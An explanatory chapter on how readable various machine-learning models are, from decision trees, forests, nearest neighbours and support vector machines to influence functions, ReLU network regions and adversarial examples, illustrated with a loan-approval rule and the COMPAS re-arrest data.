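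A better learning algorithm would not remove this redundancy, because for some rules every exact tree contains it. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove this with a rule that says yes if at least one of m conditions holds. Whichever condition a tree tests first, it must still check the others if that condition fails. Every exact tree therefore has a path on which m − 1 conditions fail and the last one holds, even though the last one is enough for a yes. If a lender sends an application to a human reviewer whenever it shows any of 20 warning signs, one path lists 20 answers to explain a decision that needs only one.

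They also checked published trees from learners that search for the best small tree. Between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant, and one path with five tests needed only two. Trees in textbooks also had redundant paths.

A redundant path is still correct, since its tests together guarantee the decision. Anyone can use it unchanged to check that the lender followed its own rule. But the extra tests can mislead someone who reads the path as an explanation. Izza and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is distracted from the symptoms that matter.

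### Forests and boosted trees

A single tree can change a great deal when a few training examples change, because a different first test alters everything below it. A random forest, which Breiman introduced in 2001, makes use of this instability by storing many trees, often hundreds, and returning the answer that most of them give. To make the trees differ, the learner grows each one from its own random sample of the examples and considers only a random selection of the input variables at each split.

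Voting helps because the trees make different mistakes. If three trees are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The trees in a random forest share much of their training data and repeat some of each other's errors, so the gain is smaller.

A forest of five tiny trees can store the loan rule. Two trees test only x1, and the other three test x2, x3 and x4, one each. Each tree votes to approve if the answer is yes and to refuse if it is no. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) defines such an ensemble by strict majority, which here means at least three of the five votes. A steady income adds two votes for approval and each other yes adds one, so the forest approves when 2·x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 3, which is the linear form of the rule.

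The forest approves the applicant (1,0,1,1) by four votes to one, but no single path explains why. The first tree approves anyone with a steady income, yet an applicant with only a steady income gets two votes and is refused. Explaining the approval means finding answers that guarantee a majority whatever the other answers are, such as the steady income and the home. Such answers are easy to find with five one-test trees. In a forest of several hundred deep trees, one answer can affect many votes, and its effect in each tree depends on other answers. Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding some kinds of explanation can then take a prohibitive amount of computation, even though every test can be inspected.

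Numeric variables make this harder, because each tree has its own cut points and the boxes of different trees overlap. Darwiche reports forests whose cut points divide a single variable into thousands of intervals. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) measure a forest's complexity by adding up the tests and leaves of all its trees. The lender's single tree scores 15, and a forest of 500 trees of that size scores 7,500.

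A boosted model also stores many trees, but the learner builds them in sequence, and each leaf contains a number instead of a vote. The model adds the numbers from the leaves an applicant reaches. Suppose the learner starts by giving every applicant a score of 0.5, the overall approval rate. Among applicants with a steady income, the actual rate is 7 in 8, or 0.875, so a first tree that tests x1 stores +0.375 for yes and −0.375 for no. The second tree corrects the errors that remain. If it tests x2, its leaves store +0.125 for yes and −0.125 for no. The applicant (1,0,1,1) now has a score of 0.5 + 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.75, and later trees adjust it. For yes/no decisions, practical versions usually add log-odds, as logistic regression does, and shrink each correction so that no single tree dominates.

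If each tree tests only one variable, all the trees for that variable add up to a single stepped curve, and the ensemble is an additive model that a person can plot. Trees that combine several variables don't simplify this way. A path through one of these trees gives only one term of a long sum, and that term corrects the output of the earlier trees, so it means little alone.

### Rudin's case for readable models

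Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who co-developed CORELS, argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, lenders, courts and hospitals should use a readable model instead of an ensemble with a separate method to explain its decisions.

Her main objection is to explanations that come from a second, simpler model built to imitate the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so any explanation that leaves the original necessary must be wrong somewhere. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about one decision in ten. The second model may also use different variables from the first. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the variables, and concluded that the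 scores depended on race. Rudin replies that they may depend on race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

She also points out that COMPAS doesn't take account of the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider it themselves, and some may not know they need to. The score needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake.

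Angelino and colleagues, including Rudin, used CORELS to look for a readable alternative. It found this list for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

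The researchers split ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, into training and test sets in ten different ways. On average, the rule lists were right for 66.5% of people in the test sets. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, counting medium and high scores as predictions of arrest. Random forests, boosted trees and several other methods showed no statistically significant improvement.

These results are a strong argument against paying for a secret score on this task, but they are weaker evidence about complicated models in general. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. The readable list's predictions were also not good, since it was wrong about one person in three.

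The rule list didn't remove the racial disparity either. Both models wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. But the list uses only age, sex and prior offences, so the researchers could look for the source of the gap. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 prior crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can then debate whether a court should use those variables.

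### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her claim is mainly about tables of meaningful variables, such as income or prior offences. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by FICO, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well, and an additive model by her team won a prize. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different learning algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find faults in the data, then correcting those faults.

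Jo and colleagues searched for the best trees of limited depth under fairness constraints, which cap the difference in outcomes between groups, and compared them with other fair models on standard datasets. At the same cap, the most accurate complex models were right 4.2 percentage points more often on average than the trees. At that rate, a lender with 10,000 applications would make 420 more wrong decisions with a tree. However, the trees consistently reached almost equal outcomes between groups, which the other methods rarely did.

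This result is consistent with Rudin's view, which is only that a readable model need not be less accurate. A small tree is just one kind of readable model, and in the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues, another kind, an additive model, slightly outperformed boosted trees. Rudin also objects to comparisons on fixed datasets because they leave out the repeated cleaning and redesign that a readable model makes possible. But a lender can't assume that a readable model will match a forest on the lender's own data, so it has to build both and compare them.

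Rudin proposes making such comparisons a legal duty. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. She concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies would find it harder to profit from a model that anyone can copy. She answers the objection that people will game a published model by arguing that a good credit score should reward real improvements in creditworthiness. This answer works for paying off debts, but less well for a variable that applicants can change without becoming more likely to repay.

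### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why we might expect an accurate readable model to exist. The set contains every model whose accuracy on a dataset is within a chosen margin of the best, say one percentage point. It is named after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A finite dataset gives too little information to separate models finely, so the set may be large and varied, and if so, it is likely to include a simple model. Rudin thinks this is common because very different learners often perform about equally well on the same data. But she presents this as a theory, and even where a simple model exists, it may be hard to find.

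The re-arrest data provide an example. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use only age and prior offences, it found another list with accuracy comparable to that of COMPAS:

1. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is under 25 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The two lists give different predictions for some people. Only the first predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, and only the second predicts it for a 24-year-old with two prior offences.

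Rudin regards this variety as useful because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them. A court could drop sex from the rule, for instance, with little or no loss of accuracy. But the variety also limits what anyone can learn by reading a single model. The first list uses sex, but the second predicts about as well without it. The prediction for the 19-year-old also depends on which list the court adopts.

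## Models that keep their training examples

A nearest-neighbour model stores past cases with their outcomes, plus a way of measuring how similar two cases are. It decides a new case by looking up the most similar old ones, so the lender has to keep the training examples, which it could discard after training a weighted sum or a tree. The statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the method in 1951.

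### Deciding by the nearest cases

Suppose the lender records income and debt in thousands of dollars and has five past loans on file. A new applicant has an income of 50 and debts of 20. The distance to loan A is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the same formula gives the other four distances.

| Past loan | Income | Debt | Outcome | Distance from the new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 23 | repaid | 5 |
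| B | 50 | 26 | defaulted | 6 |
| C | 42 | 26 | defaulted | 10 |
| D | 62 | 15 | repaid | 13 |
| E | 35 | 28 | defaulted | 17 |

The lender also has to choose k, the number of neighbours that vote. With k = 1, the model copies A's outcome and approves, but with k = 3 it refuses by two votes to one.

Units matter more here than in a linear model, where a new unit only changes the size of a weight. If the lender enters debt in dollars but leaves income in thousands, the debt differences become 3,000, 6,000, 6,000, 5,000 and 8,000, and income hardly affects the distances. The three nearest loans are then A, D and B, so the model approves. Practitioners usually rescale the variables to a similar spread first, but rescaling is also a decision about how much each variable should matter.

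With k = 1, the decision boundary between A and B is the line of points equally far from both. The whole boundary is made up of straight pieces like this one, and the model never stores any of them.

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved that with unlimited examples, copying the outcome of the nearest one gives an error rate at most twice the lowest that any method could achieve. Suppose 10% of applicants with a certain income and debt default. The best possible rule predicts that they all repay and is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour model copies the outcome of one past applicant with practically the same income and debt, so it is wrong whenever the two outcomes differ, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summarized the result by saying that the nearest neighbour contains half the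 information in an infinite sample.

### Precedents, deletion and privacy

With k = 3, the lender can tell the refused applicant that two of the three most similar borrowers defaulted. This is how the model reached its decision, so the explanation is accurate. But these cases don't show whether income or debt mattered more, or what the applicant would have to change.

Deleting a record is also simple. If customer A asks the lender to erase her data, the lender removes her row and recomputes anything else that used it, such as the scales for income and debt. The model is then exactly what it would have been if she had never applied. With k = 1, the new applicant's nearest case is now B, and the approval becomes a refusal.

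Keeping the rows creates a privacy problem, though, because anyone who obtains the model obtains the customers' records. Even someone who can only query the model can learn about a customer when k = 1. A stranger who knows A's income and debts can enter them and learn whether she repaid, because no other case is nearer to A than her own.

The model contains no general statement of its rule either. The lender could measure the distance between two applicants by counting how many of the four yes/no questions they answer differently. If it stored all 16 applicants with their decisions, it could reproduce the loan rule with k = 1. The rule refuses the applicant who has only a steady income. If the file lacked that applicant, it would contain no statement that a steady income alone is insufficient, and the decision could depend on a vote among the four stored applicants who differ from this one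 in a single answer. The lender approved three of those four, so the vote would wrongly approve the missing applicant.

Distances also become less useful as the number of variables grows. If people answered 1,000 yes/no questions at random, two of them would almost always differ on between 450 and 550. Each person's nearest neighbour would then be nearly as different from them as the farthest. Real answers are correlated, which lessens the problem, but irrelevant questions still add noise to every distance.

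### Support vector machines

A support vector machine keeps only the training examples that determine its boundary. A perceptron stops at any flat boundary that separates the classes, but a support vector machine finds the one with the widest margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples on either side. For the loan rule, the formula 2·x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 with a threshold of 2.5 leaves a gap of 0.19 on each side, while 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 + x4 with a threshold of 3.5 leaves only 0.13. No boundary leaves more than 0.19, so a support vector machine trained on all 16 applicants learns the first formula.

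Eight of the 16 applicants lie exactly at the edge of the margin. These are the support vectors, and the lender could drop the other eight without moving the boundary. The model computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

and approves if f(x) is at least 0. Here xᵢ is a stored applicant, yᵢ is +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal, and αᵢ is a weight that the learner finds, which is zero for every example that isn't a support vector. K is the kernel, a measure of similarity. The linear kernel is the dot product xᵢ·x, which for yes/no questions counts the yeses that two applicants share. These weights, with b = −5, give the widest margin:

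| Stored applicants | y | α |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income and one other yes (3 applicants) | +1 | 4 each |
| No steady income, all three others (1) | +1 | 2 |
| Only a steady income (1) | −1 | 8 |
| No steady income, two of the others (3) | −1 | 2 each |

Every term of the sum contains the new applicant x as a factor, so x can be moved outside the sum: f(x) = (Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ)·x + b. The part in parentheses is a single list of weights. The weight on x1 is 3 × 4 − 8 = 4, the weight on x2 is 4 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 2, and the weights on x3 and x4 are also 2. The model is therefore 4·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + 2·x4 − 5, which is the first formula doubled. The lender can discard all the examples and store only these five numbers. Other values of α produce the same five numbers, including a set in which the applicant in the second row gets zero, so α doesn't reliably measure how important an example is.

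The Gaussian kernel, K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. With this kernel, a model can represent even the exclusive-or rule for fraud checks. Suppose the model stores all four combinations of u and v, with every α equal to 1, b = 0 and γ = 1. The kernel is then 0.37 for two applications that differ in one statement and 0.14 for two that differ in both. If only u is true, the score is 1 + 0.14 − 0.37 − 0.37 = 0.40, so the model flags the application. If neither is true, the signs reverse and the score is −0.40.

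With this kernel, x is inside the exponential with xᵢ, so it can't move outside the sum. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) described the general idea as mapping inputs into a space with very many dimensions and drawing a flat boundary there. For quantities like income and debt, the Gaussian kernel's space has infinitely many dimensions, with terms for income, debt, income squared, income times debt and so on, so nobody can write out the list of weights. The review *Kernel methods in machine learning* notes that many methods come from replacing the dot product with a kernel.

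A person can therefore interpret a Gaussian model only through its examples, by checking which ones added most to a score. This works with four support vectors, but when thousands each add a little, no short list of examples explains the decision. Deleting an example is also harder, because removing a support vector means solving for the α values again. Removing any other example leaves the solution unchanged.

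### Are neural networks kernel machines too?

A neural network's file contains no training examples, but Domingos (2020) argues in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that its weights are effectively a superposition of them. The earlier perceptron is a simple example. Its training added one applicant's answers (1, 0, 1, 0) to the starting weights and subtracted another's (0, 0, 1, 0). For an applicant with four yeses, the starting score is 1. The first correction adds 2 through the weights and 1 through b, and the second subtracts 1 through each, giving 2, the same score that the finished weights give.

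Domingos extends this to any model trained by gradient descent, the method of small downhill steps that trains neural networks. For an input x, the gradient ∇y(x) lists how much the output y(x) would change if each weight rose slightly. The argument has three steps:

1. Training on an example xᵢ moves the weights along ∇y(xᵢ), by an amount that depends on the model's error on xᵢ.
2. That move changes the output for a new input x in proportion to the dot product ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ).
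3. Adding up these changes over all examples and all of training gives the difference between the final output and the untrained model's output.

In the limit of infinitely small steps, the theorem states that

y(x) = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b, where K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ) dt

The integral runs along the path the weights took during training, so Domingos calls K the path kernel. The coefficient aᵢ is an average of the error signal from example i, and b is the untrained model's output.

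In a linear model the gradient is the input, so the similarity between two examples stays the same throughout training. In a network the gradient also depends on the current weights. In the two-neuron loan network, for instance, changing a weight into neuron A affects an applicant's score only while A is above zero for that applicant, and training can switch A on or off. Two applicants can therefore be similar early in training and unrelated later. Someone who has only the finished weights can't compute the path kernel, because it also requires the training data and the weights from every stage of training.

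Domingos acknowledges that aᵢ and b depend on x, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. A support vector machine, for example, fixes its α values before any new applicant arrives. If the coefficients can change with every applicant, one can write almost any function in this form, so the form alone explains little. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, also found these coefficients difficult to interpret. They pointed out that only the output's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine. They proved a version for steps of realistic size, but its error term can grow with the sum of the squared step sizes. In their experiments, with 10,000 steps of 0.01, that sum is 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a close match.

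One of Domingos's two larger conclusions is that networks should fail far from their training examples, as kernel methods do. Courtois and colleagues found partial support for this when they trained a network to fill in outlines of shapes. It was almost 100% accurate on shapes like those in training but failed on more complicated ones. A simple procedure would solve every case by moving along each row and switching between outside and inside at each edge. But on a one-dimensional version of the task, a network with a suitable design learned the correct procedure. After training on rows with 10 marked pixels, it made almost no errors on rows with 20. The theorem applies in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict which outcome will occur.

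Courtois and colleagues show that the gradient for the last layer's weights is the list of activations entering that layer, so the path kernel contains whatever the hidden neurons have learned to compute. This weakens the other conclusion, that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of data.

### Which training examples does an answer depend on?

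The path kernel explains an answer after the fact. People more often want to know what the answer would have been without a particular training example. Deleting the example, retraining the network and comparing the answers would show this, but it takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check of just 50 examples that took 2,550 training runs of a small language model, because the whole experiment was repeated with 50 random starting points.

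Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to deep learning in 2017. The influence of a training example z on the model's error for a query z′ is

∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the loss, a measure of error, and the Hessian H describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. H⁻¹∇L(z) is the direction in which the weights would move if z counted slightly less, and the product with ∇L(z′) shows how that move would affect the query.

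A model that stores one number, the average of three repayment times of 2, 4 and 9 months, predicts 5 months. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the 9-month loan is 5 − 9 = −4. Dividing by the number of examples, 3, gives an estimated change in the prediction of −1.33 months if that loan is removed. The true change is −2 months, because the average of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimate assumes a tiny change in an example's weight, so it would be far closer with thousands of loans.

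The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both conditions. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence in a network therefore measures how the trained model responds to giving an example more weight, and doesn't directly predict the result of retraining without that example. H is also very large, with 10¹⁶ entries for a network with 100 million weights, so researchers use approximations. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights.

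### How reliable influence estimates are

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions "consistently perform poorly in most settings". The newer evidence is more varied, partly because researchers test different things.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the top-ranked examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained small language models with and without sentences showing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept only the queries that the full model got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was 30%, compared with 100% for a plain word search. For facts, the ranking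 reached at most 35%.

Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", and a sentence about Paris alone could help it connect Paris with France. Removing the sentences that supported each fact lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, which means that much of what the models knew didn't depend on those sentences.

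In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by teaching a 4-billion-weight model invented facts. When they increased the number of documents stating each fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents recovered by one method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. The share recovered by another, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

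They traced part of the problem to the usual loss. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word, so a word the model has learned thoroughly contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. But finding every document that states a fact is a different task from predicting the effect of deleting one, because if 50 documents state the fact, deleting one may change nothing.

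*MAGIC* (2025) predicts how deleting training examples would change a model by calculating how each example affects the whole training run. It reports correlations near 1.0 between predicted and actual results after retraining without a small share of the data, while older methods often stayed below 0.4. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.22 over a full training run of an 86-million-weight model, although it reached 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model.

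The answer also depends on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and found little agreement between methods based on gradients, methods based on internal activations and methods based on word overlap.

Even a perfect method would face the randomness of training. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) warn in *f-INE* that the same example can appear critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. To account for this randomness, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as an effect on the range of models that a dataset could produce. In *MathaMAGICal*, rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with a different random seed, but patterns across families of text did. An auditor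 can therefore trust a finding about a type of training data more than a claim that one document caused an answer.

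## Neural network weights and the decision boundaries they define

A ReLU network's decision boundary follows from its weights in a simple way, because max(0, z) either passes z on unchanged or replaces it with zero. Once we know which hidden neurons are on (z above zero), only multiplication and addition remain, so the output is a weighted sum of the input variables. Inputs that switch on the same neurons have the same weights in this sum, and together they form a linear region.

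### A different linear rule in each region

No single weighted sum can express the exclusive-or rule for fraud checks, which flags an application when exactly one of the statements u and v is true. Two hidden neurons are enough:

- H = max(0, u + v)
- K = max(0, u + v − 1)
- flag if H − 2K is at least 0.5

The output is 0 if neither statement is true, 1 if one is true and 2 − 2 = 0 if both are. To see the whole boundary, suppose that u and v can take any value, such as 0.7 for a statement that is probably true. The plane then has three regions:

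| Region | H | K | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u + v at most 0 | off | off | 0 | never flag |
| u + v above 0, up to 1 | on | off | u + v | flag if u + v is at least 0.5 |
| u + v above 1 | on | on | 2 − u − v | flag if u + v is at most 1.5 |

The network flags every point in the diagonal band between the lines u + v = 0.5 and u + v = 1.5. Each edge of the band is straight, like the boundary of a linear separator. The network's formula changes from one region to the next along two other lines, u + v = 0 and u + v = 1, where the decision stays the same.

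For a neuron in the first hidden layer, a line or hyperplane separates the inputs that turn it on from those that leave it off. Neurons in later layers receive nonlinear functions of the input, so their boundaries can bend or split into separate pieces. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) gives an example with one input x. The first layer computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 1 − x), and the next computes c = max(0, 4a + 2b − 3). Neuron c is on when x is below −0.5, off in the middle, and on again above 0.5, although it has only one bias. In another example from the paper, a network with two inputs and three layers of two neurons each divides the input space into 20 regions, while its first layer alone produces four.

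### How many regions a network has

With N hidden neurons there are at most 2^N on/off patterns. For a single hidden layer of m neurons and n input variables, the largest possible number of regions is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. For 100 neurons and two inputs, this gives 5,051. If the same 100 neurons receive a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, all 2^100 patterns can occur, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

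Depth can multiply the number of regions. Serra and colleagues proved that a network with one input and L layers of n neurons each, where n is at least three, can make a maximum of exactly (n + 1)^L regions. Thirty neurons can make up to 31 regions in one layer, but up to 1,331 in three layers of ten. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) had already shown that the maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers. But when inputs outnumber neurons, Serra and colleagues found that a single layer can make more regions than a deep network of the same size.

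Trained networks don't seem to come near these limits. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) discuss a network of 3n + 4 neurons that computes a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, so 64 neurons give more than a million teeth. Adding a little random noise to its weights destroys most of them. They also trained ordinary networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted the regions along straight lines through the input space. The count stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training.

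In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), the same researchers counted regions on flat two-dimensional slices. Before training, the count was about half the square of the number of neurons, or 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20, and training changed it little. It stayed far below the maximum even when the networks had to memorise random data. But lines and slices are a tiny part of a 784-dimensional space. When the input has more dimensions than the network has neurons, the paper's upper limit is again 2^N, so the total may still be enormous.

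Exact counts of a network's linear regions are rare. Serra and colleagues obtained them for MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of a region in the literature, which give one small network from three to seven regions. They proved that counting regions is intractable in general under all six, even for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, it is hard even to decide whether a network has more than one region. There is therefore probably no fast general way to tell whether a deep network computes only a single weighted sum of its inputs.

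Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that a region has, on average, at most twice as many neighbours as there are input variables, whatever the network's width or depth. For the digit images, this limit is 1,568. Crossing into a neighbouring region switches exactly one neuron on or off. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites measurements in which regions moved away from the data points and towards the decision boundary late in training.

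### Many sets of weights for one function

Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the output, as long as each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 32 neurons has 32! orderings, about 2.6 × 10³⁵, and all of them compute the same function. As with neuron B earlier, we can also multiply a neuron's bias and incoming weights by any positive c and divide its outgoing weights by c. The output stays the same because max(0, c·z) = c·max(0, z), so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function.

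This makes it risky to compare two networks weight by weight. Take the lender's two-neuron network and a copy in which A and B have swapped places. Both make the right decision for all 16 applicants. If we average their weights position by position, both hidden neurons become

max(0, 1.5·x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 2.5)

The averaged network wrongly rejects the three applicants who have a steady income and exactly one other yes. The two original networks computed the same function, and averaging them failed only because it mixed A with B.

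Researchers therefore align networks before merging them. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Git Re-Basin, a 2023 method that reorders one network's neurons to match another's and then combines the two networks. For the lender's networks, this would undo the swap and recover the original exactly.

Alignment can't remove every difference, though. The network max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u) also outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four combinations in the fraud check. Its hidden neurons subtract one statement from the other instead of adding them, and no reordering or rescaling turns them into H and K. Both networks fit training examples that contain only the four combinations equally well, but at u = v = 0.5 this network outputs 0 while the earlier one outputs 1.

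Activations, like weights, can change while a network's outputs stay the same. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) rescaled neurons in large image classifiers without changing the classifiers' outputs, then applied standard measures of similarity between activations. None of the eight measures that returned a value showed the networks to be exactly equivalent.

Armenta instead describes each decision by the linear rule of its region, which splits the output into one contribution from each input variable and one from all the biases combined. For the lender's applicant with four yeses, both neurons are on and the rule is 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + 2·x4 − 5. The contributions are 3, 2, 2, 2 and −5, which add up to A + B = 4. For an applicant with only a steady income and a home, neuron A is off, the rule is 3·x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 3, and the home contributes 1 instead of 2. These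 contributions stay the same however we reorder or rescale the hidden neurons.

A description that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices isn't necessarily more useful. When Armenta used these contributions to detect manipulated images, ordinary activations from the last hidden layer worked better with five of six detectors. The contributions also describe the rule only around one input, so an auditor would need them for many inputs to learn what the network does elsewhere.

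### Treating weights as data

Weight-space learning trains models whose inputs are the weights of other models. Such a model might predict how accurate a network is without running it on test data, or search a large collection for a network suited to a particular task. Han and colleagues also cover models that generate new weights, for example to save training time.

A model that read the weights as a plain list would have to learn that all 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings of a 32-neuron layer are equivalent. One way to build this into the model is to have it summarize each neuron from its incoming and outgoing weights and add up the summaries, which gives the same total in any order. Other designs treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the connections between them. A third approach, probing, avoids the problem by feeding chosen inputs into the network and recording its responses.

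Rescaling has to be handled separately. It changes a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights but not their product, so using these products can make a model insensitive to scale. Han and colleagues list extending these methods to large models as an open problem.

### How near the boundary lies to ordinary inputs

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. Many of these altered images, called adversarial examples, also fooled networks that the team had trained separately. Adversarial examples show that the decision boundary passes very close to ordinary images, but only in certain directions, since random noise of the same size usually leaves the answer unchanged.

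*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's score. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314. Raising the numbers with positive weights and lowering the others by this amount increases the score by 3,072 × 0.0314 × 0.05, or about 4.8. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the changes would mostly cancel and typically move the score by only about 0.09.

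This calculation applies directly to a linear model, so the effect doesn't require hidden layers. In a ReLU network it is exact only while the image stays in one region. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance to the nearest region edge in their MNIST networks as roughly 0.4/N to 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. They suggest this distance as a rough lower limit on the size of an adversarial change, because two inputs in the same region are unlikely to get different answers. The limit is weak because most region edges aren't part of the decision boundary.

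### Defects or unfamiliar patterns?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that networks use patterns that really do predict the class but that people can't see, and that an attacker alters those patterns. This contrasts with the view that adversarial examples are defects, places where the boundary is slightly wrong because training data are limited.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, and a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. It was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Since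 the visible content of the training images gave no useful information about their labels, the network must have learned from the small alterations.

In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so a network that relied on visible content would have learned to give wrong answers. The network still classified about 44% of ordinary images correctly.

Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) by constructing adversarial examples that did not fool other networks. Training a new network on them taught it nothing useful about ordinary images, so these examples did seem to be plain defects. The two results are compatible, because the original experiment shows only that some adversarial changes carry real information about the class. Still, if a network relies partly on patterns that people can't see, an explanation that mentions only visible ones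 leaves out part of what the network uses.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the learner repeatedly alters the training images to fool the current network and then trains it on the altered versions. On CIFAR-10, researchers commonly test such networks with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that can change each colour value by up to 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports about 74% accuracy under this test, compared with close to 100% for the best networks on unaltered images. It estimates that people would level off at around 90%, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object. The test covers only the attacks that were tried, so a stronger attack could lower the network's score, and showing that no allowed change would fool the network requires a proof.

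### Growing a tree from a network's answers

When a network's weights are unreadable, researchers can try to translate the network into a form people can read. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the full account of Trepan, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a network. Trepan doesn't use the weights, so it also works on ensembles and other models.

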